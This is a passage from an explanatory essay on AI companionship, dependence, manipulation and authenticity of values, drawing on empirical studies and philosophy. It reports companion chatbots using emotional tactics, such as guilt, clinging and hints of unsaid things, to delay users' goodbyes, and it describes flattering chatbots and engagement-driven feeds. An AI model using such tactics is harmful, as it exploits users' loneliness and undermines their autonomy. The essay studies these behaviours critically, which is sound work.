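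Research also has yet to show lasting benefits from AI companionship that would justify the risk. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial over 20 daily sessions that varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health.

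### Losing practice at judging

People often lose skills to technology, usually without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values.

Judgment about values is a skill that is unusually hard to replace. Someone who has stopped working out what she cares about may not notice when a chatbot gives her the wrong answer, because she would need the same skill to check it. By contrast, someone who can't navigate will still notice if GPS takes her to the wrong town.

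None of these studies tested whether people's unaided judgment gets worse after months of relying on a chatbot. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data told Claude they couldn't think for themselves, and one group of summaries describes people asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from other people. But the transcripts don't show what these users were like before they began relying on Claude. Some may have turned to it because they already struggled to make decisions and had nobody else to ask.

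Even then, the help could create or deepen a weakness, which *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls "pathogenic vulnerability". An AI companion might relieve someone's loneliness each evening while displacing the friendships that would have ended it. The paper offers a philosophical account of how this could occur and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Making it hard to leave

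Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer without the user or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium extras, never used them. The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies,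 since a model could also have learned them from being trained for engagement or from clingy characters in fiction.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five based on the audit. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

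| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for her | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

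All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write more in response to every tactic. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why anyone stayed. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. The hint was the most effective tactic and did not make people significantly more likely to say they would give up the app, so a company has little commercial reason to avoid it.

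These experiments show that a companion can delay someone's exit by a minute or so, which is a much weaker effect than coerced dependency. Participants had only just met Jessie and lost nothing serious by leaving. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but the researchers did not test this.

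The best evidence that leaving can be painful comes from people who lost a companion without choosing to. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Some of the most reliant users in Sharma and colleagues' data were distressed by message limits or the possible loss of a conversation. The system's owner controls all of these things. If the owner threatened such a loss to keep people paying, or to make them accept something they objected to, their dependence would be coerced.

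### Adapting values to keep access

None of these studies measured people's values before and after a long period of dependence, so nobody knows whether people adapt their values to keep a system. It is plausible, because Schwartz points out that people usually come to care less about values they can't easily attain. If a companion makes comfort effortless while friendship seems harder than before, someone might gradually care less about friendship.

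She might also adapt for the companion's sake. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who were emotionally dependent on Replika often saw the chatbot as having needs that they must meet. Someone who believes this may put the chatbot's supposed wishes ahead of her own interests, and Sharma and colleagues suspect this is one way attachment could do harm.

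### When is it reasonable to defer?

People defer to doctors, lawyers and wise relatives, and would manage badly if they didn't. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister may want an honest opinion, and a chatbot that kept asking about her own values would be evading the question. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings of flagged conversations could reflect a genuine desire to defer.

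This objection also exposes a weakness in their measurements. In their test of the model that predicts approval, the grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", even though the phrase hardly changes who is making the decision.

Medicine has safeguards that chatbots mostly lack. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have great power over patients, because they control access to treatment and shape how patients understand their illness. Doctors therefore receive training in ethics and must act in the patient's interest and respect her decisions. A patient can usually seek a second opinion, and she defers to her doctor mainly on medical facts. A surgeon can estimate how many years an operation might add to her life, but she decides whether those years are worth a painful recovery.

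Similar conditions would make it safer to defer to a chatbot. The owner should not profit from keeping the user dependent, and she should be able to take her records elsewhere. In the invented example, portable records would make it easier for her to leave and an active circle of friends would give her a good alternative, so the owner would have little power to act against her.

She would also need to know what she was deferring to. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so they had not knowingly chosen flattery. Letting people choose may not be enough. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the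 most useful advice. It is unclear how many would have picked it if they had known what it was designed to do.

Even informed deference is safe only if a person can tell when it has gone wrong. A patient can often tell whether a treatment has relieved her pain, but someone who defers about what matters in life gets no signal that clear. She therefore needs to keep making some of those judgments herself and to stay close to people who will disagree with her.

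## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence?

When a friend tells a woman that she was unfair to her sister, or a companion app tells her that it will be lonely if she logs off, each is influencing her through her feelings. Most people would call only the app manipulative, even though the friend may well be blunter.

Philosophers ask two questions about manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's guilt to learn where she has hidden a bomb. This looks like manipulation, and most people would think it justified. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, we would have to decide whether the interrogator did wrong before we could say whether he manipulated her. Calling an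 act manipulative would then give no reason to condemn it, because the word would already mean that the act was wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation*, also defines manipulation before judging it, since a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her from a serious health risk. Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case, and offers two quite different ones, meant to cover important kinds of manipulation but not all. The history of the other definitions partly supports his caution.

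### Bypassing reason

A natural idea is that manipulation differs from persuasion by working around a person's reason instead of through it. Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulators bypass or subvert reason. The clearest cases are imaginary. In one by Alfred Mele, a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. Without involving her own reasoning, they install the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and remove whatever values were holding her back.

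Ordinary manipulators rarely have such tools. Gorin imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture in speeches to win religious voters. His manipulation works only if his listeners reason from the quotations to the conclusion that he is like them.

Loosening the definition of manipulation to include all non-rational influence, meaning influence that works by something other than reasons and evidence, would seem to make it too broad. It would cover guilt trips and flattery, but also graphic health warnings. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative. Nor is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of her own behaviour, or dressing up for a job interview, even though one smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like every day. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk,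 2024) adds that people usually accept what a credible source tells them without consciously thinking it through, and nobody calls that manipulation.

Defenders of the definition can reply that emotions are often a way of responding to reasons. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, and a picture may help a smoker take seriously a risk she knew only as a statistic. This would explain why the health warning isn't manipulative, but defenders still need a way to tell fitting appeals to emotion from manipulative ones, which is close to what the definition was supposed to provide.

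### Covert influence

In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative words, a change they would have had little chance of noticing. As Sunstein recounts, people who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer themselves, and the same happened with positive posts. The experiment caused alarm because it implied that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings at will.

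*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats covertness as the defining feature of manipulation. On this account, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, even if she tried to work out what was affecting her. Deception is one way to manipulate someone, because it plants a false belief.

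The definition explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them, since they had wrongly thought they understood their own motives. It also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open, as when a persuader wants people to see her reasons or a robber wants his victim to see the gun.

Guilt trips and nagging are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites an example by Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels very guilty and cancels, although she can clearly see what he is doing. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides even less, since both the method and the aim are obvious.

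Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take this into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulation succeeds only if she is unaware of it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) mention another possible reply in *Online manipulation*, which is that open guilt trips are really a form of coercion.

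Neither reply fits Janice well. Her father didn't need to hide anything, he made no threat, and knowing what he was doing didn't protect her. The experiments with slanted writing assistants also suggest that people can't always correct for influences they know about, because telling participants about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

Secrecy helps a manipulator, but it doesn't seem to be essential. People trying to cancel a subscription through page after page of obstacles often know exactly what the company is doing. Making secrecy part of the definition could also have a bad practical effect. Klenk argues that if exposing an influence meant it was no longer manipulation, it would be tempting to train users to spot tricks instead of regulating the companies that use them.

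### Interfering with reasons

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reason instead of bypassing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

One of Gorin's examples shows the appeal of this idea. Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She demands an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening, and her doctor has already decided not to provide it. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides that it is too risky. Everything he says is true, and she thinks about it before deciding. But she believes in trying any treatment that might improve her health, so by her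 own values she makes the wrong decision, as he knew she would.

It is less clear whether the reasons that matter are the ones a person believes he has or the ones he really has. Gorin also describes Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who hopes to inherit his money, shows him the best available arguments against God's existence. Jacques accepts them and kills himself. If only his beliefs matter, James didn't interfere, because Jacques reasoned well from them. But judged by the reasons he really had, Jacques made a terrible mistake, and James exploited it.

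In other cases the target makes no mistake by either standard. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her only sound arguments and sensible advice in the meantime, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. A presidential candidate cares only about global warming and knows she can't win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, and wins. Then she pushes through environmental measures that most of her voters oppose. She seems to have manipulated her supporters, even though Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones, so they had good reasons to vote for her and acted on them.

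Renzo could reply that the voters lacked important information about what she meant to do in office. It is harder to say this of the friend, because the man never told his lie and trusting him did her no harm. Gorin concludes that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. They will often use good reasons, since those often work best. In later work, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The man's arguments were sound, but he would presumably have used bad ones if they had won her trust faster.

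The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive fit this description well, because a reply could be accurate and still be chosen only for its predicted effect on the user's opinion.

### Trickery

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello believe that his faithful wife is betraying him, and Othello kills her. Iago's conduct closely fits a definition of manipulation that Robert Noggle developed in 1996. Noggle holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, for example by lying to her or making her feel guiltier than she should. Barnhill accepts most of this definition but adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest.

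But reasonable people can disagree about the ideals. One may think a remark calls for anger, and another that it calls for mild annoyance. Noggle therefore judges manipulation by the manipulator's own ideals, just as whether someone is lying depends on what she believes. On this view, someone who spreads a mistaken fear she sincerely holds is not manipulating anyone.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, shows how much Noggle's definition excuses. A racist school principal speaks to a student from an oppressed group with elaborate condescension because he sincerely thinks she ought to fear people like him. On Noggle's definition, he may not be manipulating her. Egon, an egoist, believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, so under this definition he can lie to them and play on their emotions without manipulating them. By the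 same logic, a developer who sincerely believed that more screen time was good for everyone could not manipulate users into it.

Some philosophers prefer an objective standard for this reason. But they then need a way to excuse people who pass on a false belief in good faith, and they have to say which emotions are objectively appropriate.

The view that manipulation is trickery also explains pressure poorly. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. He need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's later account, from 2025, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and holds that pressure does this by making people act against their better judgement. This fits nagging, where a parent might buy a phone to get some peace while still thinking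 it a bad idea. It fits Carola's case less well, because she may correctly judge that eating a bad meal is better than letting Mark hurt himself.

### Pressure and mixed definitions

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King explain manipulation in terms of pressure. They imagine a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it and could refuse, but that would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with her, so he takes it. She has neither persuaded nor coerced him, and they place manipulation between the two. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver take a similar view, on which coercion begins when the incentive is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

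The pressure account easily explains nagging, peer pressure and Janice's father. It can't explain Iago, who misleads Othello by planting a handkerchief and puts no pressure on him. Most of the account's defenders accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so the other forms need a different explanation.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that covers both deception and pressure. A person attempts to manipulate someone if he tries to influence her behaviour by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts only if he aims it at a weakness that will make her unable to resist.

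Rudinow's own best-known example is a hard case for this definition. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her too, although she believed nothing false and had no obvious weakness.

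It is hard to distinguish manipulating a person's situation from manipulating their mind. This weakens the reply that he manipulated only her situation, while the definition is about minds. If someone threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way, he changes the other person's options, yet he seems to interfere with her mind as directly as a liar would.

Definitions that count either trickery or pressure as manipulation also don't explain what the two have in common. Klenk points out that this matters for design, because a disclaimer might address hidden influence but not pressure.

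Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no strict definition, and that we call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating a person like a machine. On this view, the resemblance is stronger when the influence exploits someone's vulnerabilities, is hidden, or affects her in ways she doesn't want. None of these features is required, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and ordinary influence. This account seems to match how people use the word, but it doesn't settle borderline cases.

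### Can a system manipulate without intentions?

Nearly all these definitions require someone to intend something. Marcia Baron points out that it would sound odd to apologise for manipulating someone without realising it. But she thinks that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions, and that wanting to get one's way while being reckless about how is enough for manipulation. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant gifts make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she does not consciously intend to.

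Joan has motives she could discover, but a feed algorithm presumably has none. We could conclude that software never manipulates, or does so only in a loose sense. We could instead drop the requirement of intention, but then a very tall stranger who intimidates people by accident might count as a manipulator.

Klenk proposes a middle way between these options, defining manipulation as influence that aims at some effect using a method that was not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. A manipulator uses whatever works. Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether their targets see good reasons to act as they do.

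An aim in this sense doesn't require a mind, because it can be a function. Klenk gives the example of a tool that tests several versions of a website and automatically installs the most successful one. If that version contains a deceptive design, the site's owner is manipulating customers without having intended to trick them.

Suppose a recommender optimised only for engagement learns, like the feed in the ten-day example, that outrage keeps a user scrolling. The influence may well be hidden and exploit a weakness, but nobody intended that, so it isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. The company would become a manipulator if its staff found out how the feed worked and kept it for that reason. Noggle's definition gives a similar result, because the engineers weren't trying to make anyone angrier than she should be. Under both definitions, the answer depends on what people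 inside the company knew and wanted, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Klenk's answer doesn't depend on any of this. The feed shows posts because they hold attention, not because they give people reasons to vote for someone or buy something, so it functions manipulatively whatever its engineers intended.

This is an advantage, but it makes the definition very broad. Suppose the same recommender shows someone a careful article about vaccines because she is likely to click on it. This still counts as manipulation, even though she ends up better informed, because the recommender selected the article in the same way as the outrage. Dressing up for a job interview also seems to count, which was a problem for the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation.

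Klenk accepts that lovers and parents of young children often manipulate harmlessly, and that whether manipulation is wrong depends on the context. Klenk also admits that the definition might make all generative AI manipulative, which would blur the boundary it is supposed to draw. Indifference alone is therefore a weak reason to condemn a system, though it is a good reason to examine one more closely.

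### Nudges

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word "nudge" for a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive influence meant to help people make better choices. Examples include a nutrition label and a cafeteria that puts its healthiest food at eye level. Susser and colleagues don't consider the label manipulative, because it encourages people to stop and think. They consider the cafeteria's arrangement plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias and is meant to work without people noticing, but they say it may still be justified if the benefits are large enough.

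Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the cafeteria manager probably isn't manipulating his customers, since he wants them to choose well and isn't trying to make their attitudes worse. Klenk thinks he is manipulating them, because he picked the arrangement for its effect and not to show anyone why salad is better.

Defenders of nudges often argue that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one must come first. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. They conclude that if people are going to be influenced anyway, choosing the influence that helps them cannot be manipulative.

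The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival off the train.

The reply works against the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that nudges are wrong, because Jones wanted to hurt his rival, whereas the surgeon wants to help her patient. She still has to defend the particular framing she chose. Similarly, every feed has to put some post first, and no design is neutral if Verbeek is right, but a company can't defend an order that exploits its users by pointing out that it had to choose one.

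### Why is manipulation wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered, because of cases like the hidden bomb. Many think it always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Others think there is only a presumption against it, which some situations cancel completely. For example, a footballer who tricks a goalkeeper into diving the wrong way has nothing to apologise for. Baron combines these views, holding that manipulation is sometimes innocent and that a good enough reason can justify it when it isn't. Cohen rejects even the presumption, because manipulation in Cohen's view includes the small non-rational influences people constantly use to put each other at ease.

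Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it can't fully explain it, because manipulation sometimes helps people. Manipulators usually gain at their target's expense. A company that plays on people's loneliness to sell subscriptions, for example, takes their money and perhaps their time. But suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He has done her a great favour, yet it would still have been better if he had found an honest way to do it.

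Another explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. The friend is a difficult case here too, since he helped her keep to her own decision. Perhaps he reduced her autonomy for an evening to protect it for years. Sarah Buss doubts the explanation more generally. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a fully autonomous person would not want a life without any manipulation, because falling in love often involves a good deal of it. One answer is that a person who chooses based on false information may fail to get what she wanted, and that this is a loss of autonomy even though she made the choice herself.

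A third group of accounts holds that manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Claudia Mills says a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", picking whichever one moves the other person, whether or not it justifies anything. Renzo connects this with Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, since the manipulator makes someone's own reasoning serve his plan. Renzo thinks this is true even of well-meaning manipulators like the friend, who wants the woman to be happy but imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

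Disrespect is the most natural explanation of what was wrong with the friend's act. This explanation is harder to apply to software, because a feed has no attitude towards its users. Any disrespect would have to come from the people who run the feed without caring how it gets its results.

Sunstein argues that manipulation compromises people's freedom and agency and also threatens their well-being. Part of his case comes from familiar objections to paternalism, which hold that people may know best what fits their own values, can learn from their mistakes, and may be entitled to direct their own lives. Learning from mistakes matters particularly for values because, as Nguyen argues, people find out which values suit them by living with them. Sunstein also compares liars and deceivers to thieves because they take people's money, time or votes without their consent, and he proposes a legal right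 against manipulation.

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in itself. She thinks that when it is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. To defend this view, she would need to identify such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, including the friend's, if what he did was wrong.

### Three cases compared

Three examples make the definitions easier to compare. In the first, a chatbot that developers trained to explain moral reasons clearly gives a user a sound argument for caring more about animals. In the second, a companion chatbot tells lonely users that it will be lost without them. The company knows that this message exploits their loneliness but keeps it because they go on paying. In the third, a feed optimised for engagement happens to show a user many posts about status, and she comes to care more about status. Nobody intended this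 change, and it doesn't increase engagement.

Under most of the definitions, the feed didn't manipulate her, because nobody was trying to change her. The change could still be harmful, and it may matter more to her than a few months of unwanted subscription fees.

| Manipulation is... | Sound moral argument | Exploiting loneliness | Accidental value shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No, since users still think about whether to stay | No, unless the posts worked without any thought on her part |
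| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes, if repetition changed her and reasons did not |
| Intentional covert influence | No, if the user can tell that it is arguing for a view | Yes, if users don't see through the tactic | No, because nobody intended it |
| Intentional interference with responding to reasons | No | Yes, if guilt distorts their view of their reasons | No, because nobody intended it |
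| Deliberately failing to track reasons | No, unless the developers chose the argument only because it works | Yes | No, because the shift was not deliberate |
| Trickery | No, if the developers think the argument is sound | Yes, if the company thinks the guilt is unwarranted | No, because nobody tried to mislead her |
| Non-coercive pressure | No | Yes, because leaving comes at the price of guilt | No |
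| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | Yes, on both counts | No, because nobody attempted either |
| Resemblance to operating a machine | Very little | A great deal | Some, since the influence is hidden and perhaps unwanted |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No, because the chatbot's function is to reveal them | Yes | Yes for how the feed holds her attention, but no for the shift, which is a by-product |

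## When is a changed value still the person's own?

The feed that accidentally led a woman to care more about status may not have manipulated her, but she might still wonder whether the new value is really hers. Philosophers call a person's own values authentic, but they disagree about what makes a value authentic.

Asking her would not settle whether the value is still her own, because she would judge her values partly by the one the feed strengthened. An engineered update that only half works may leave a person torn and unhappy, but one that works completely leaves her content, so her approval is weakest as evidence when the update has been most successful.

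### Endorsement

Even so, on the best-known account, a desire is someone's own if they approve of having it. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is happy to be an addict. When the first man takes the drug, a craving he has disowned overpowers him, whereas the second man acts on a desire that is fully his. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the same decade. Applied to values, this view implies that status is the woman's own value if, on reflection, she wants to be someone who cares about status.

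This view is attractive because it explains how someone can feel that a habit, such as constantly checking her phone, is not really part of her. It also doesn't require people to invent their values from nothing, which nobody can do.

An early objection to Frankfurt's view was that it leads to a regress. If a desire is mine because a second desire approves of it, something must make the second desire mine too, and a third desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she is satisfied with what she cares about and has no unresolved conflict over it. But a thorough, engineered change to someone's values could also make her wholehearted.

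Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* takes a standard for decisions from the philosopher David Brink, and this standard has a similar gap. Under it, people are authentic when they act on the ideals they sincerely and reflectively accept at the time. Karlan imagines Hallie, a hiring manager committed to treating every applicant fairly, who uses an algorithm to cut more than 250 applications to 15. If the algorithm is biased, as such tools often are, she has acted against her own commitment without knowing it.

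The standard explains well what went wrong for Hallie. But if years of using the algorithm had led her to care about speed instead of fairness, the same decision would match her values, and the standard would count it as authentic. The standard only compares what people do with what they currently value, so it can't detect whether their values have changed.

In a story by Alfred Mele, a dean has an academic named Beth brainwashed into working harder. Afterwards she wholeheartedly endorses a life of constant work, so on Frankfurt's view her new values are her own. Frankfurt accepted such conclusions. He pointed out that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does.

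Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Dworkin's early account avoided it by adding a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that manipulation, deception and similar influences have not corrupted the person's reflection. This condition gives the expected answer about Beth, but by looking at her past instead of her present approval. It also leaves open which influences corrupt reflection and which improve it.

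### How the value formed

Mele designed the story to show that the past matters. Beth's colleague Ann became devoted to her work over many years by thinking about what she wanted from life. The brainwashers study Ann and give Beth the same values, which Beth now endorses as firmly as Ann does. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, only their histories can explain the difference.

Mele describes a darker pair of cases. Chuck has deliberately hardened himself until he enjoys killing people. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until manipulators give her values like Chuck's overnight, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Mele thinks it is much harder to blame Sally than Chuck, although their motives are the same.

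According to Mele, the manipulators bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to examine a value and reject it. They also left her with values she couldn't readily shed. Mele requires only that nobody gave people their values in this way, not that people once chose them.

John Christman's historical account gives more weight to the person's own judgment. On this account, a value is authentic unless she would feel alienated from it after learning how she came to have it and reflecting on it competently and without distortion. Feeling alienated means rejecting the value and experiencing it as something foreign that constrains her.

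In 1991, Christman judged whether a desire was a person's own by whether she would have resisted the process that produced it. He later judged by how she feels about the value in light of its history. The later test handles some cases better. For example, a man whose father bullied him into working hard might have resisted the bullying and still be glad as an adult that he works hard.

Christman's test gives plausible answers about the woman with the feed, and it allows the same history to matter to one person but not to another. Suppose she learns that a formula for predicting clicks filled her screen with content about status for two years. She might not mind, since everyone gets their ambitions from somewhere. Or she might be dismayed that she gave up friends for something a formula happened to promote.

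The test has more trouble with Beth. When she hears about the brainwashers, she may want to thank them, because she now judges everything by how much work it helps her do. Christman can reply that they distorted her reflection by creating the outlook from which she reflects. But then we need a way to recognise distortion that doesn't depend on her answer, and the test was supposed to depend on it.

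### The problem of upbringing

Parents usually choose some of their children's values long before the children can evaluate those values. A mother who teaches her son to be honest, for example, is deliberately shaping his values. If values instilled this way didn't count as a person's own, nobody would have any values of their own.

Frankfurt's view passes this test easily, because it implies that a man whose parents taught him honesty, and who is glad they did, has made the value his own. But a woman whose parents taught her that wives must always obey may be just as wholehearted, and the view would then count that value as her own too.

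Christman can tell the two cases apart if the second upbringing also taught her never to question what she was told, because she would then be poorly equipped to reflect on how she was raised. This seems right, but few parents encourage their children to question everything, so someone has to decide how much questioning is enough.

Mele's account has the opposite problem. A three-year-old has hardly any capacity to examine her values, so ordinary upbringing bypasses very little. The same could be said of a cult that raises children from birth. The best way to distinguish them may be by whether the children can later revise what they were taught. Children usually become able to do this in an ordinary upbringing, and many do so as teenagers, while a cult tries to prevent it.

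Another of Mele's stories suggests that whether a value is authentic doesn't depend only on whether someone planned it. Diana, a goddess who can predict everything in a deterministic universe, creates an embryo because she knows that the resulting man, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and makes decisions as anyone else would. Mele uses the story to test whether free will is compatible with determinism. If Ernie's values are not his own, it is hard to say what an ordinary man with the same childhood in the same universe has that Ernie lacks.

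Schools face a practical version of the problem. Ron Aboodi, a philosopher who works on education and autonomy, considers a teacher who holds back the flaws in a popular argument until students have felt its appeal, and another who uses tone of voice and images to keep a class's attention. Neither teacher simply gives reasons, but both methods seem harmless, unlike using fear or shame to stop students questioning a view. In Aboodi's account, one significant danger of manipulation in education is that it can hinder a student's "deliberative project", even if it involves no deception and is meant for the student's good.

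Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen use "deliberative project" to mean a person's continuing effort to manage her own conduct by committing herself to ideals, plans, policies and goals. A child has only the beginnings of such a project, so her upbringing can, without wronging her, give her values she never chose, provided that it also helps her develop the ability to run such a project herself.

### Wanting only what is available

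People's values can also change because their options do. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster named this process after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster defines adaptive preferences as those that form when a person unconsciously stops wanting what she can't have, which spares her frustration.

Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit their circumstances. An injured pianist may decide to stop longing to perform and learn to love teaching. She knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox doesn't and would be wrong about his own reasons if asked.

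He also distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning. Someone who has lived only in the country may prefer it until she tries the city, and may still prefer the city after she has to move back. Her preference is then based on experience of both. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. The fox would probably eat the grapes if they fell at his feet.

A lonely woman who comes to care less about friendship because a chatbot is always available may have an adaptive preference. Nobody brainwashed her or intended the change, and she would endorse her new view. Prunkl's *Human Autonomy at Risk?* lists adaptive preference formation among the challenges from AI that have received much less attention than online manipulation.

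We could use Elster's distinction to check by making friendship easier for her again, perhaps by introducing her to people who share her interests, and seeing whether she starts to care about it as she once did. If she did, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she still preferred the chatbot after a fair trial of both, her preference would look more like a considered choice. The check isn't conclusive, because years of isolation could leave her too out of practice to enjoy company. People also don't always come to care less about what is hard to get, since scarcity tends to make them care more about power and security.

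Christman's test deals fairly well with these cases. The pianist can learn the full history of her love of teaching without feeling alienated from it. The lonely woman might be upset to learn that she stopped valuing friendship because it had become hard. But she might also refuse to believe the explanation, since adaptive preferences serve to avoid that sort of pain.

### Choices that change the chooser

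If the later self is an unreliable judge of a value shift, we could instead accept the shift whenever the person would have agreed to it beforehand. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why this test often fails.

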